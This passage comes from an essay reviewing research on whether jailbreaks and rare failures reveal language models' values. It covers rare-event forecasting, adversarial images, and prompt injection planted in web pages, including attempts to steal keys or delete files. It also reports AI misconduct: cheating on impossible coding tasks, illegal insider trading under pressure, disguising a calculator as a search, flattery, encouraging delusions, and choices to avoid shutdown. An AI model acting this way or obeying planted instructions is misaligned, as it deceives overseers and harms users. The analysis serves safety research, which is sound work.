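So the absence of incidents is evidence against bad values, though here it is weaker evidence than an incident would be for them. Its strength depends on whether bad values would have caused an incident. If a badly motivated model had almost no opportunity to misbehave, so that its chance of causing an incident was 12% instead of 40%, a period without incidents would lower the belief that the model has bad values only from 50% to about 49%.

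Carlsmith doesn't claim that good behavior so far settles the matter. One worry, which the essay calls the "nearest unblocked neighbor," is that an AI that strongly wants some outcome but won't lie to get it may find an equally harmful route that involves no lying. This is close to a model jailbreaking itself, except that the model follows every rule it has learned and exploits what the rules leave out. Carlsmith also thinks it is extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives in systems smarter than people.

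### Would bad values have shown by now?

Adrià Garriga-Alonso's *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025) takes the boldest optimistic position. Garriga-Alonso is "fairly convinced" that developers are already getting models to follow their intentions, and argues that models learn what is good and bad from human text and need only modest further training to favor the good. Jailbreaks, on this view, confuse a model about how to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness but don't turn it evil.

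Confusion should shrink as models become more capable, and Garriga-Alonso checks this prediction against research by FAR.AI. Without explicit safety training, larger models weren't consistently harder to break. They did learn more efficiently from training on attacks, but attackers gained even more from extra computing power. Garriga-Alonso fairly calls the result roughly a wash, so the trend does not yet give much support to the confusion account.

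Better evidence comes from an experiment by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. A model acting as a stock trader received a tip about a merger, came under pressure from colleagues, and traded on the tip illegally. The rate of misbehavior fell to nearly zero when the instructions strongly discouraged this and rose to nearly 100% when they encouraged it. Garriga-Alonso infers that the model had been guessing what its managers wanted. That fits the results, but a model that breaks the law whenever its employer seems to want it to is obedient rather than good. Clear instructions also don't always prevent misbehavior. One commenter cited Anthropic's own figures for Claude Opus 4.5, which cheated on 35% of impossible programming tasks even when the prompt told it not to and asked it to report the problem.

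The obvious objection is that models have behaved well because they were too weak to gain anything by behaving badly. Garriga-Alonso answers that they were also too weak to hide their plans. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so we would have read any plan to take over the world, and nobody had seen one.

This is a good answer to the claim that models want power and are biding their time. It is a weaker answer to Soares (2023), who argues in *Quick takes on AI is easy to control* that the real test will come when a system begins to see actual ways to subvert humanity. A model that sees no such opportunity has no reason to plan for one, whatever its values, so both sides would predict clean reasoning. Soares adds that developers may not get to retrain if they are wrong. The evidence also dates from November 2025, and models have become much more capable since.

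### What ordinary conversations show

Anthropic and OpenAI have both studied large numbers of conversations, so claims about typical behavior no longer have to rest on personal impressions. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) started with 700,000 conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025. They kept the 308,210 in which the answer depended more on judgment than on facts, and had Claude models label the values each reply expressed. They counted any consideration that seemed to guide a reply as a value, even if it didn't reflect a stable disposition.

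"Values in the Wild" found 3,307 values in conversations with Claude. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4% of the conversations, professionalism in 22.9% and transparency in 17.4%. Undesirable values, such as dominance and amorality, each appeared in less than 0.16%, and most in about 0.01%, or roughly 30 conversations. Some of those conversations looked like possible jailbreaks, where an optimist would expect to find such values.

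The values that stayed most constant from task to task were helpfulness, transparency and thoroughness. These describe a good professional, but someone can be thorough while helping to cause harm. Ethical values were easiest to see when Claude resisted a user, and it resisted strongly in only 3.0% of conversations. Everyday use therefore provides a lot of evidence about Claude's manner but little about what it does when helping would cause harm. A request from someone with bad intentions is more informative about that than a typical request, such as one for help with a cover letter.

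To protect privacy, the method discards features that appear in only one or a few conversations, so it misses the rarest behavior. Claude may also be inclined to see Claude's replies as helpful, although human reviewers agreed with the extracted values 98.8% of the time.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a kind of harm that a refusal test would miss. They examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 2025 for signs that the model might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgments on the user's behalf, or take over personal decisions. The most common serious problem was severe potential for distorted beliefs, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude confirmed users' elaborate beliefs that relatives or government agencies were persecuting them.

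Sharma and colleagues removed users with malicious intent before they counted, so their figure comes close to an average over people who aren't attacking the model. The same screening also removed about a tenth of the conversations that showed moderate or severe problems. In 0.048% of conversations, there were signs that a user's beliefs had actually become distorted. This is probably an underestimate, since people who act on a false belief may not come back and mention it.

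The rate also varies widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of these harms, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of use. A model can therefore have a low overall rate largely because so many people ask it about code. Users also rated the problematic conversations more favorably than usual, so a developer who trains on user ratings could make the problem worse without noticing.

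OpenAI's replay studies mostly support the optimists. Across the GPT-5 series, Williams and colleagues knew of only one significant new form of misalignment in ChatGPT traffic, in which GPT-5.1 used a calculator and presented it as a search. Their audit of GPT-5.4 found none. The method also correctly predicted 92% of the time whether a problem would become more or less common, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. But Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehavior often varied more while one model was in use than they changed when a new model replaced it. Changes in what people ask can cause shifts of that size, so small differences in typical behavior are poor evidence that one model has better values than another.

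Outsiders can now make similar measurements. OpenAI used five of its models to replay about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and graded the replies for 19 kinds of misbehavior. One bad reply in a sample of that size corresponds to a rate of 0.001%. For the sample to have a 95% chance of containing at least one, the true rate must be about 0.003%, or three in 100,000.

### Image classifiers, where researchers can measure both

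Image classifiers are a useful comparison because people rarely dispute the correct label for an image. Carlsmith supports the optimistic side by pointing out that classifiers make mistakes under attack that no person would make, yet people still find them reliable enough for practical work.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories, such as cats and trucks. The network correctly classifies 94.78% of ordinary test images. Its accuracy is 0% under attack, when each color value may change by up to 8/255, or about 3% of its range, which people often can't see. Every photograph it classified correctly therefore has a nearly identical version that it gets wrong.

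To explain this, the researchers asked how many images the network would accept as a cat. They defined a perceptual manifold as the set of all images to which the network gives more than 90% probability of belonging to a category. To sample it, they started with random noise and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to raise the probability of "cat" until it passed 90%. Then they measured in how many independent directions the resulting images varied, using the participation ratio:

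d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

Each λ is the amount of variation in one direction, and D is the number of values in an image, here 3,072. The value of d ranges from 1, when all the variation lies in one direction, to 3,072, when it is spread equally over every direction.

The dimension d was about 10 for real photographs of a single category and about 3,060 for the images that the network accepted. Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so the network classifies vastly more images as cats than a person would, and nearly all of them look like noise. The comparison is imperfect because the photographs come from a dataset, while the accepted images come from a search that begins in noise. Even so, it shows that the search can reach "cat" from almost anywhere.

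A simplified model shows why this makes attacks easy. The squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1 averages 1/6, so two random images of 3,072 numbers each lie at a squared distance of about 3,072/6 = 512. If a set of accepted images extends in only d directions, each of the other directions still adds about 1/6 to the squared distance from a random image to the set, for a total of (3,072 − d)/6. With d = 20, that is about 509. When the set extends in every direction, this term vanishes, and the researchers' fuller formula gives a squared distance of only about 50, so an attacker starting from a random image has a much shorter distance to cover.

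If the explanation is right, networks that resist attack better should accept a narrower range of images. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 networks, whose accuracy under attack ranged from 0% to about 71%. As predicted, when accuracy under attack rose, the dimension of the accepted set fell and its distance from a random image grew. Nobody had trained these networks to have a low dimension, which makes the pattern more convincing, though it remains a correlation. Even the most robust networks had a dimension of about 250, far above the roughly 10 of real photographs. The search produced a recognizable animal in only a few of their lowest-dimensional categories.

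However, resisting these attacks does not make a network categorize images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four classifiers trained to withstand small pixel changes. They used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures that two of the classifiers confidently placed in different categories, and asked 60 people which category was right.

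Each classifier agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the images aimed at it, while the majority view of other participants predicted a person's answer at least 85% of the time. The first result is weaker evidence against the classifiers than it seems, because the two classifiers being compared always disagreed. A person had to side with exactly one of them, so the average agreement had to be 50%. The experiment could have found a classifier that people sided with far more often than its rivals, but it did not.

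On images aimed at other pairs, the same four classifiers agreed with people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. Another 17 robust classifiers, which weren't used to make the images, averaged 67.3%, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Among those 17, Reznik and colleagues found no sign that classifiers more resistant to attack agreed more with people.

Both sides can use these numbers. A classifier looks much worse on images chosen to target it than on images chosen to target something else, which supports the optimists' point about sampling. But a gap remains even when nobody has targeted the classifier, so the attacks don't explain all of it. The images were also odd and computer-generated, so they don't show how often the classifiers would disagree with people on ordinary photographs.

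### From images to values

Image classifiers show that a system can be right almost every time in ordinary use and still have a failure close to every input. A language model could likewise behave well in everyday conversation and have any number of jailbreaks, so its good behavior can't by itself show that it has learned what its developers meant. Training a classifier to resist small pixel changes constrains it only near real photographs, and it may categorize unfamiliar images quite differently from people. Similarly, training a language model against known jailbreaks could leave its behavior elsewhere much as it was.

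Salvatore and colleagues measured only images, but they suspect that language models have the same geometry, with exponentially many gibberish strings leading to any given next word. They also suggest that making a model behave well on all possible text may be even harder than the unsolved problem of adversarial images. Carlsmith would reply that nobody needs a model to behave well on all possible text. The geometry can't settle that disagreement, because it describes how many bad inputs exist, not how many a deployed model will receive.

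The comparison with image classifiers is weaker for values. A tiny change to a photograph of a cat doesn't change what it shows, so a network that changes its label has plainly made a mistake. A jailbreak that supplies a false story changes what the model has reason to believe, and people may disagree about the right response. Unreadable suffixes are closer to the altered photograph. A classifier's errors are also failures of recognition, whereas values concern what a system does with what it recognizes. In the persona attacks that Chua and colleagues studied, the model's harm signal stayed high while it complied.

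Unlike an image classifier, an agent also influences which inputs it receives, because it chooses which files to open, which programs to run and which other systems to contact. Its typical inputs therefore depend partly on its own dispositions, and conversations that users began and directed may not be a representative sample of those inputs.

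## Does use on a massive scale reach the failures that attackers find?

Optimists say that attackers choose inputs that hardly anyone else would enter. The usual reply is that when a billion people use a model, somebody will enter them anyway. Whether that is right depends on how rare the failures are, and on whether they are very unusual answers to common requests or reliable failures on requests that almost nobody makes.

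### What scale does to a small risk

Suppose each of n requests independently has the same chance e of producing a bad response. The expected number of bad responses is ne, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is one in a million and a model receives a million requests, the expected number is one, but the chance of at least one is 63%. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same numbers in a footnote but gives the chance as 1, which is the expected number. The expected number is close to the chance only when ne is small. At ten million requests, the expected number is ten and the chance of at least one bad response is 99.995%.

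Jones and colleagues point out that deployed models process billions of requests a day. At one billion, a one-in-a-million risk produces about 1,000 bad responses daily. If some requests are riskier than others, e is the average of p(x) over the traffic, so the calculation depends only on typical behavior. A developer who knew that average precisely would already expect the 1,000 failures, but a test with a few thousand requests can't detect a rate that low.

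If a service gains ten times as many users who ask the same sorts of things, the model will fail ten times as often, but its values will be the same as before. The added harm matters a great deal to a company deciding whether to release the model. In the dispute about values, the number of failures adds no evidence beyond the failure rate. Scale matters there only if it shows that the failures attackers find also happen when nobody is attacking, because then the inputs attackers use aren't so unrepresentative.

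### Forecasting the riskiest request

Jones and colleagues tried to predict, from a small test, how risky the worst request in a much larger deployment would be. Their method works even when every response in the test is harmless, because it uses the elicitation probability p(x), the chance that request x produces a harmful response. A request with p = 10⁻⁴ is far more worrying than one with p = 10⁻⁹, although a tester who sends each once will almost certainly see two refusals.

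The forecast takes five steps:

1. Measure p for every request in the test.
2. Turn each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). The score rises with p and has no upper limit, so extending a trend in the scores can never predict a probability above 1.
3. For each score, find the share S of test requests that score at least as high. In a test of 1,000 requests, S is 1/1,000 for the riskiest, 2/1,000 for the next, and so on.
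4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores. The slope a is negative, because higher scores are rarer.
5. Extend the line to the share 1/n, where n is the number of requests expected after release.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extreme events such as record floods. For a wide range of distributions, the largest of many samples follows one of three patterns. In one, the Gumbel distribution, log S falls in a nearly straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect this pattern, but their main evidence is that it fits the data.

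Let Q be the score at the share 1/n. Then log(1/n) = aQ + b, and since log(1/n) = −log n,

Q = −(log n + b)/a.

The paper prints −(log n − b)/a, which seems to be a slip in the sign of b. Turning the score back into a probability gives

−log p = exp(b/a) × n^(1/a).

Because a is negative, −log p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has p = 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest of 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁴. These two points determine a line on which −log p shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in n.

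| Number of requests | −log₁₀ p for the riskiest | p for the riskiest |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 1,000 | 4 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 0.017 |

A tester who sent each of the 1,000 requests once would very probably see nothing wrong, yet among 100,000 requests the forecast expects one that breaks the model about once in 60 tries. (With the printed sign, the same line would put the riskiest of the first 100 requests at 0.99, when the test had found 10⁻⁶.)

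To test the method, Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, and had a version of Claude without the usual refusals write 100,000 prompts designed to get each one answered. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability that a model would produce one specific harmful sentence, rather than any harmful answer. When they used 900 prompts to forecast results for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is a loose standard, but a tester who only counted failures would have had no forecast. Across a wider range of prompt counts, 72% of the forecasts were that close, and some misses were so large that the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

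Another of their experiments involved no attacks. Claude wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives a model, for assistants with various personalities in fields such as sales and medicine. The model under test then answered multiple-choice questions, such as whether to carry out a change that would temporarily shut it down. Forecasts from a small test of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 0.05 on average, or by 0.14 when no prompt in that test had raised the probability above one half. Testers can therefore forecast the rare misaligned choices that result from ordinary variation in a model's job description, although picking an option in a quiz is very different from acting on it.

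All these forecasts assume that test and deployment requests come from the same distribution. For ordinary chat over a few months, this seems reasonable. When Williams and colleagues forecast GPT-5.4's misbehavior from its predecessor's conversations, they estimated that with a perfectly realistic simulation, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Their largest actual error was much bigger. They predicted 1.7 cases of the calculator trick per 100,000 turns and observed 35.2, but the main cause was unrealistic simulation of the model's tools, not a change in what people asked.

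The assumption also limits how far the forecasts support the reply to the optimists. The method predicts the extremes of a larger amount of the same kind of traffic the tester sampled. It can forecast the most effective prompt among many written to extract chemical recipes, or the worst cover letter among many requested, depending on the sample. It provides no reason to think that people who want cover letters will ever write the prompts that extract chemical recipes.

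### Rare answers to plain requests

Angell and colleagues looked for rare answers to a fixed request. In their first experiment, they repeated 313 harmful requests from a standard test set, such as one for help writing an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details, without adding a jailbreak. They generated one answer to each request by always using the model's most likely next word, and then drew 10,000 answers at random.

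| Model | Requests with a harmful answer in one try | Requests with at least one in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Part of the right-hand column may be noise, because another model judged which answers were harmful. If that judge wrongly flagged just one harmless answer in 10,000, it would find a "harmful" answer to 63% of requests even if every answer were harmless. Olmo's low figure suggests that the judge's error rate is lower than that, unless the rate depends on which model it is judging. A uniform error rate would also not easily explain the large differences between models.

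The result fits Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. In 10,000 tries, the model may produce by chance the opening words that an attacker would otherwise have to supply.

Drawing 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues developed a shortcut based on importance sampling. They build an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often, in this case by partly erasing its refusal direction. They then sample k answers from the copy, let the judge mark each answer y as harmful (h = 1) or not (h = 0), and correct for the alteration:

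estimated p(x) = (1/k) × Σ h(y) × P(y | x) / Q(y | x)

Here P is the probability that the original model would write that answer, and Q is the probability that the copy would. Suppose there is only one harmful answer, which the original gives once in 10,000 tries and the copy gives every second try. Among 1,000 samples from the copy, about 500 are harmful, and each counts for P/Q = 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The average over all 1,000 is 0.0001, which matches the original's rate. If the 1,000 samples came from the original instead, they would contain no harmful answer about nine times out of ten. To keep the copy close to the original, the researchers could blend the two models' word probabilities or let the original take over after the opening tokens. With this method, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴.

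Because these estimates took less compute, Angell and colleagues could also study rewording. They had xAI's Grok 3 reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to defeat the models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated chance of a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was 1.3 × 10⁻⁷. For one rewording with much the same meaning, it was 0.28, about two million times higher. In a direct check on 100 requests with 100 tries each, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the originals and 61% of the worst rewordings.

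These are the worst of 25 versions, so finding them still took a little searching. Some rewordings also made the request milder. For example, one about disputing a credit card charge dropped the user's admission that the aim was to trick the store. But the result is the best evidence that a small change to a plain request can cause a failure, and that finding such a change can take no skill. If people used the original xenophobia question and its 25 rewordings equally often, the average chance of a harmful answer would be at least 1%, about 80,000 times the estimate from testing the original wording alone.

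Although these requests are free of attacks, nearly all of them ask for something harmful, so they aren't ordinary use. The one test on harmless questions was small, covering flattery and fabrication in two models with 20 questions per trait. The questions were also leading. Some stated an opinion and invited the model to agree, and one asked about the mating habits of a nonexistent octopus. Angell and colleagues chose such questions because a typical harmless request has a negligible chance of producing either fault, roughly as an optimist would have predicted, and they could not have checked estimates that small by direct sampling.

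### How well can researchers measure rare behavior?

In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) had a very small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, answer 20 short, ordinary prompts from the public collection WildChat 50 million times each. They searched the billion answers for seven oddities that a simple program can recognize, including swearing, Chinese characters and goblins. When asked whether it was healthy to feel empathy for suffering video game characters, the model swore about once in 56,000 answers, though nothing in the question invites swearing. A billion such requests would produce about 18,000 replies with swearing, so a model's rare answers do reach people who have done nothing unusual. It is harder to establish whether much worse conduct appears in the same way, because a program can't recognize it as easily.

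PosteriorBench mainly compares methods for producing realistic examples of rare behavior without first generating a billion answers. Its 21 tasks cover behaviors with rates between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻¹, and no method both used little compute and produced faithful examples. Telling the model to misbehave, or altering its activations, used little compute, but the examples stopped getting more realistic after about 100,000 runs of the model. On one task, altering activations produced strings of half-words with an obscenity in them, unlike the swearing in the real answers. Training on real examples kept improving the results, which caught up with those of the other methods after about a million runs, but researchers want to avoid the compute needed to find those examples.

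Xun and colleagues found that less realistic samples led to less accurate estimates of how often a behavior occurs. They also tried the methods that need less computation on four tasks with much larger models and found a similar lack of realism. The same problem could affect Angell and colleagues' smallest estimates, because their method also samples from a model with altered activations. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 direct samples, which is enough to confirm a probability of one in a thousand but far too few for one in ten million. Their findings about rewordings that became dangerous are better supported, since direct sampling confirmed many of them.

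For still rarer events, with probabilities from 10⁻⁵ down to 10⁻⁹, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that methods which search for a triggering input often find none and estimate the probability as exactly zero. The researchers knew the true rates for the tiny models they tested, so they could tell that the zeros were wrong. Someone testing a large commercial model doesn't know the true rate, and could easily conclude from a failed search that the model is safe.

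### How much real traffic is hostile?

A billion users include many attackers, and it is surprisingly hard to say how many. The reply to the optimists, however, assumes that people reach failures without attacking.

Most public counts measure toxic language. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, combined 2.2 million conversations from six collections. The user's text was toxic in about 5% of the conversations, and both the user's text and the model's reply were toxic in 1.6%. Two of the collections came from public events for breaking models, but they supplied only 3.5% of the conversations. *ShareChat* (2025) found toxic text from users in 6.8% to 9.7% of conversations shared from five services, depending on the detector. The rate was 3% to 4% on Perplexity and 11% to 13% on Grok. Toxic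 conversations made up nearly a third of a larger version of WildChat. According to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), the version for general use leaves out these 1.54 million conversations and keeps the other 3.20 million.

Toxicity and hostility are different. A violent story, or an abusive message that a user pastes in for advice, may count as toxic, while a polite request for a nerve agent recipe may not. The range from 3% to a third mostly shows how much the figure depends on who uses a service.

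Companies' own figures measure different things. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes safety classifiers that refuse 0.05% of production traffic, or one request in 2,000. That figure includes false alarms and excludes whatever the classifiers miss. Anthropic (2026) also reported banning 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million in its January 2026 update for the previous half-year. But the company also bans accounts for use from unsupported regions and for other breaches of its terms, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that more people were attacking the models.

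Hostile requests can cause most of a model's failures even if they are a tiny share of its traffic. Suppose that a model receives a billion requests a day and that one in 2,000 is hostile. If hostile requests succeed 1% of the time, they cause 5,000 failures. If ordinary requests fail once in a million, they cause about 1,000. Ordinary requests would cause more failures than hostile ones only if they failed more than five times in a million. Both failure rates are invented, but they show why a total count of failures isn't evidence that failures happen without attackers unless the two kinds of traffic are separated first.

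The reply is strong when the concern is safety, because it may not matter who caused a failure. A company that releases a model to a billion people also releases it to every attacker among them. But the optimists never denied this, and Pope acknowledged it.

### Do people stumble on machine-searched strings?

Ordinary people do invent their own attacks, and these look much like other conversations. Creo and colleagues compared toxic and normal conversations on a dozen measures, including length, vocabulary and predictability. The differences averaged 0.016 on a scale from −1 to 1. The clearest difference was that conversations with toxic text on both sides tended to be somewhat longer. Creo and colleagues conclude that users don't seem to go beyond a certain level of complexity naturally.

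The finding is a little less striking than it sounds, because any conversation in which both the user and the model produced toxic text counted as a successful jailbreak, whatever the user intended. A crude joke that gets a crude answer will resemble ordinary chat. Still, program-optimized strings look like gibberish and would be very unpredictable text, so if they were common in real use, they should have shown up in these measures.

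Users are also unlikely to find such a suffix by accident. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens, and a billion random strings a day for a century would cover fewer than 10¹⁴ of them. Salvatore and colleagues suspect that a vast number of strings would work. But people rarely type random tokens, and a suffix that switches off refusal matters only when it follows a request that the model would refuse. Suppose that one request in a million asks for something harmful and happens to end in random text, and that one random ending in a million works. Both guesses seem generous, and at a billion requests a day they imply an average of one accidental success every 1,000 days.

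The optimists are right that ordinary users hardly ever type the kind of strings that attackers find by machine search. Jones and colleagues make a related point about testing, that a search can turn up failures too rare ever to occur in practice. But ordinary use does reach plain rewordings of a harmful request, and a few dozen people who ask for the same thing in their own words may well find one that works.

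The difference between worst-case and typical behavior can shrink quickly because people copy attacks. Once someone publishes a string that works, its frequency in real traffic no longer depends on the odds of someone typing it by chance. Creo and colleagues worry that laypeople could repeat attacks that researchers developed. But people who paste in such a string are attackers too, so copying makes misuse more common without showing that innocent use is dangerous.

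Hard prompts predict ordinary failures poorly, even when the prompts come from real users. OpenAI keeps sets of prompts that made earlier models misbehave, and Williams and colleagues compared how well these prompts and replayed conversations predict changes in the rate of forbidden content. In the 13 cases where the rate changed by at least half, replay predicted the right direction 12 times and the hard prompts 7 times, which is close to chance. The sample is small, but if a model's behavior on hard and ordinary prompts came from one underlying disposition, we would expect the hard prompts to predict ordinary behavior better than this.

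### Text that third parties plant

An honest user can encounter an attack written by someone else, because an agent that browses the web reads text from strangers, which sometimes includes instructions to the agent. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for phrases typical of such instructions and confirmed them on 9,676 pages, or about 8 in a million. About 70% of the instructions they found across all their sources were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display. Because the search relied on known phrases, it would miss subtler wording.

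An agent that opened 1,000 random pages would have a 0.8% chance of meeting at least one of these pages. If a million agents did the same, about 8,000 would meet one. In tests on 13 models, some of the smaller ones obeyed the page's commands up to 8% of the time when they received it as plain text. When the page kept its structure, which helps a model tell content from commands, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. At a rate of 1%, the million agents would obey about 80 times. But real agents don't browse at random, and the pages belonged to only 285 of the 24.8 million hosts searched. Most agents might therefore never see one, while a few see many.

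Most of the instructions that the agents would obey are trivial. Site owners wrote about four-fifths of those in the web crawl, often to get rid of automated visitors. Common ones are to produce random numbers or a story. SecurityWeek reports that a separate search by Google also found pranks, attempts to influence search results, and some malicious attacks. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* lists attempts to steal access keys and to make the agent delete all the files on a user's computer.

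Planted text therefore supports part of the reply, since attacks do reach people who would never write one. But there is still an attacker, the person who wrote the page. It is also unclear what a model's obedience to planted text shows about its values. A model that stops its work to recite random numbers has failed to recognize whose instructions count, but it may have no inclination to do harm. A model that follows a web page's instructions to delete a user's files has made the same mistake, and has also done something it had good reason to question.

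### When every copy fails together

The formula 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ assumes that failures are independent, but copies of one model aren't independent in the way that different people are. A trick that fools one clerk may not work on the next, who has different habits and may already have heard of it. Every copy of a model has the same p(x) for the same input, so if a page has p(x) = 0.9, about nine in ten of the agents that read it will obey, however many there are.

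Suppose a model handles a million requests a day and averages one failure a day. If failures are independent, at least one occurs on 63% of days, and more than five occur on only about one day in 1,700. Now suppose all the failures come from a bad page that appears once in 10,000 days, reaches 10,000 agents and causes every one of them to fail. The average is still one failure a day, but almost every day has none, and the day the page appears has 10,000. A developer who assumed independence would overestimate how many days have failures and badly underestimate the number of failures on the worst day.

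The planted text that Khodayari and colleagues found is repetitive enough to make this a realistic concern. Only 54 templates accounted for 95% of the cases, and one appeared on more than 1,000 hosts, so agents that visit different sites may read nearly the same words. An advantage of identical copies is that a developer can repair the weakness in all of them at once. But if 10,000 copies fail on the same page, a researcher gets a very precise measurement of p(x) for a single x, and much weaker evidence about the model's values than 10,000 failures on unrelated requests would give.

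## How do models fail in real use when nobody is attacking them?

Even rare failures can be expected when a model is used at large scale, but the best evidence of what they will look like is the failures that have already happened. Jailbreak tests mostly measure harmful compliance, in which a model gives users something harmful they asked for. But a model can also mislead or endanger its own user, or damage something that belongs to a stranger, without being asked to. If failures without an attacker are mostly harmful compliance, jailbreaks expose the same weakness sooner. Otherwise, a model's resistance to jailbreaks may be a poor guide to those failures.

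For each case, it helps to ask how ordinary the input was, whether the failure was harmful compliance, and how often it happened.

### Two chatbots that went wrong in public

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot, built on an early version of GPT-4, to its Bing search engine. Users soon learned that its internal name was Sydney and that it could turn hostile. One person asked where a new film was showing. The chatbot insisted that the year was still 2022, so the film wasn't out yet, and demanded an apology when the user disagreed. In a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose of The New York Times, it declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. Roose had been probing it by asking about its hidden desires, but the question about the film was ordinary, and neither user had asked for anything harmful.

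Microsoft never published a rate for this behavior. It limited conversations to five turns and blamed the behavior on sessions of 15 or more questions, although the exchange about the film had gone wrong within a few messages.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it flatter people far too much. Users posted examples of the model praising absurd business plans or congratulating someone for stopping their medication. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. It said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Before release, the usual tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good. Some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but no test measured flattery.

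The inputs here were ordinary. OpenAI published no rate for the failure, but the update had changed the model's typical behavior, not just its rare outputs, in a product with hundreds of millions of users. Searching for the worst possible prompt would have been the wrong way to find the problem. Measuring typical behavior would have worked only if someone had thought to count flattery, since the users in the trial liked the model's responses.

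### Drift in long emotional conversations

Chatbots have encouraged some people who told them about their delusions or despair. *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that expects advanced AI to be catastrophic by default, cites a figure of about 76,000 conversations a day with severe potential to distort a user's beliefs. The figure comes from Sharma and colleagues, and is the 0.076% rate they found in Claude conversations applied to 100 million conversations a day.

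Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, propose an explanation for failures like these, which is that the model drifts away from its default persona. They studied three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They instructed each model to play 275 characters, such as a reviewer, a ghost or a demon, and had it answer 240 questions as each one. They kept the answers in which it really took on the part. Then, much as Arditi and colleagues had done for refusal, they got the axis by subtracting one average from another:

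v = (mean activation as the default assistant) − (mean activation over the other characters)

The projection of a reply's activations onto v is high when the model is in its default persona and low when it isn't. There is reason to think this direction is important in the model, because it lies close to the one along which the characters differ most. That second direction orders the characters similarly in all three models.

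To see which conversations cause drift, Lu and colleagues had other AI models play the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models stayed near their default when helping with coding and writing, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. This happened with all three models and all three simulated users. The largest departures went with messages that disclosed emotional distress, pressed the model to describe its inner experience, or asked it to write in a particular voice.

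The model's position on the axis depends mainly on the user's latest message, so the word "drift" doesn't quite fit if it suggests a gradual slide. The content of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. A change of subject can therefore bring the model back. After Qwen 3 32B had played a corrupt information broker for a while, a series of practical questions returned it to its normal range. When the user then asked about getting a fake passport, it refused half the time.

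How much harm follows is less certain. In the main test, the researchers assigned the model a character, asked it something innocuous, and then asked one of 440 harmful questions. The further the first reply was from the default assistant persona, the more often the model answered the harmful question. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so distance accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation. Some of the remaining variation depends on the character. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant persona, but the demon gives more harmful answers. When the first reply was close to the assistant persona, harmful answers very rarely followed.

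This test measures harmful compliance after the model is told to play a part, so it resembles a persona-swapping attack more than a therapy conversation. The evidence that unprompted drift causes harm comes from a few case studies. In one, Qwen reassured a user who believed they were awakening the model, even after the user said their family was worried. In another, Llama 3.3 70B endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. In these conversations, a person or a model played the user and deliberately behaved in ways that might cause trouble, so the cases show that such failures can happen but not how often.

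The most useful result for the dispute about jailbreaks comes from the researchers' repair. At several layers, they replaced the activations h with

h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

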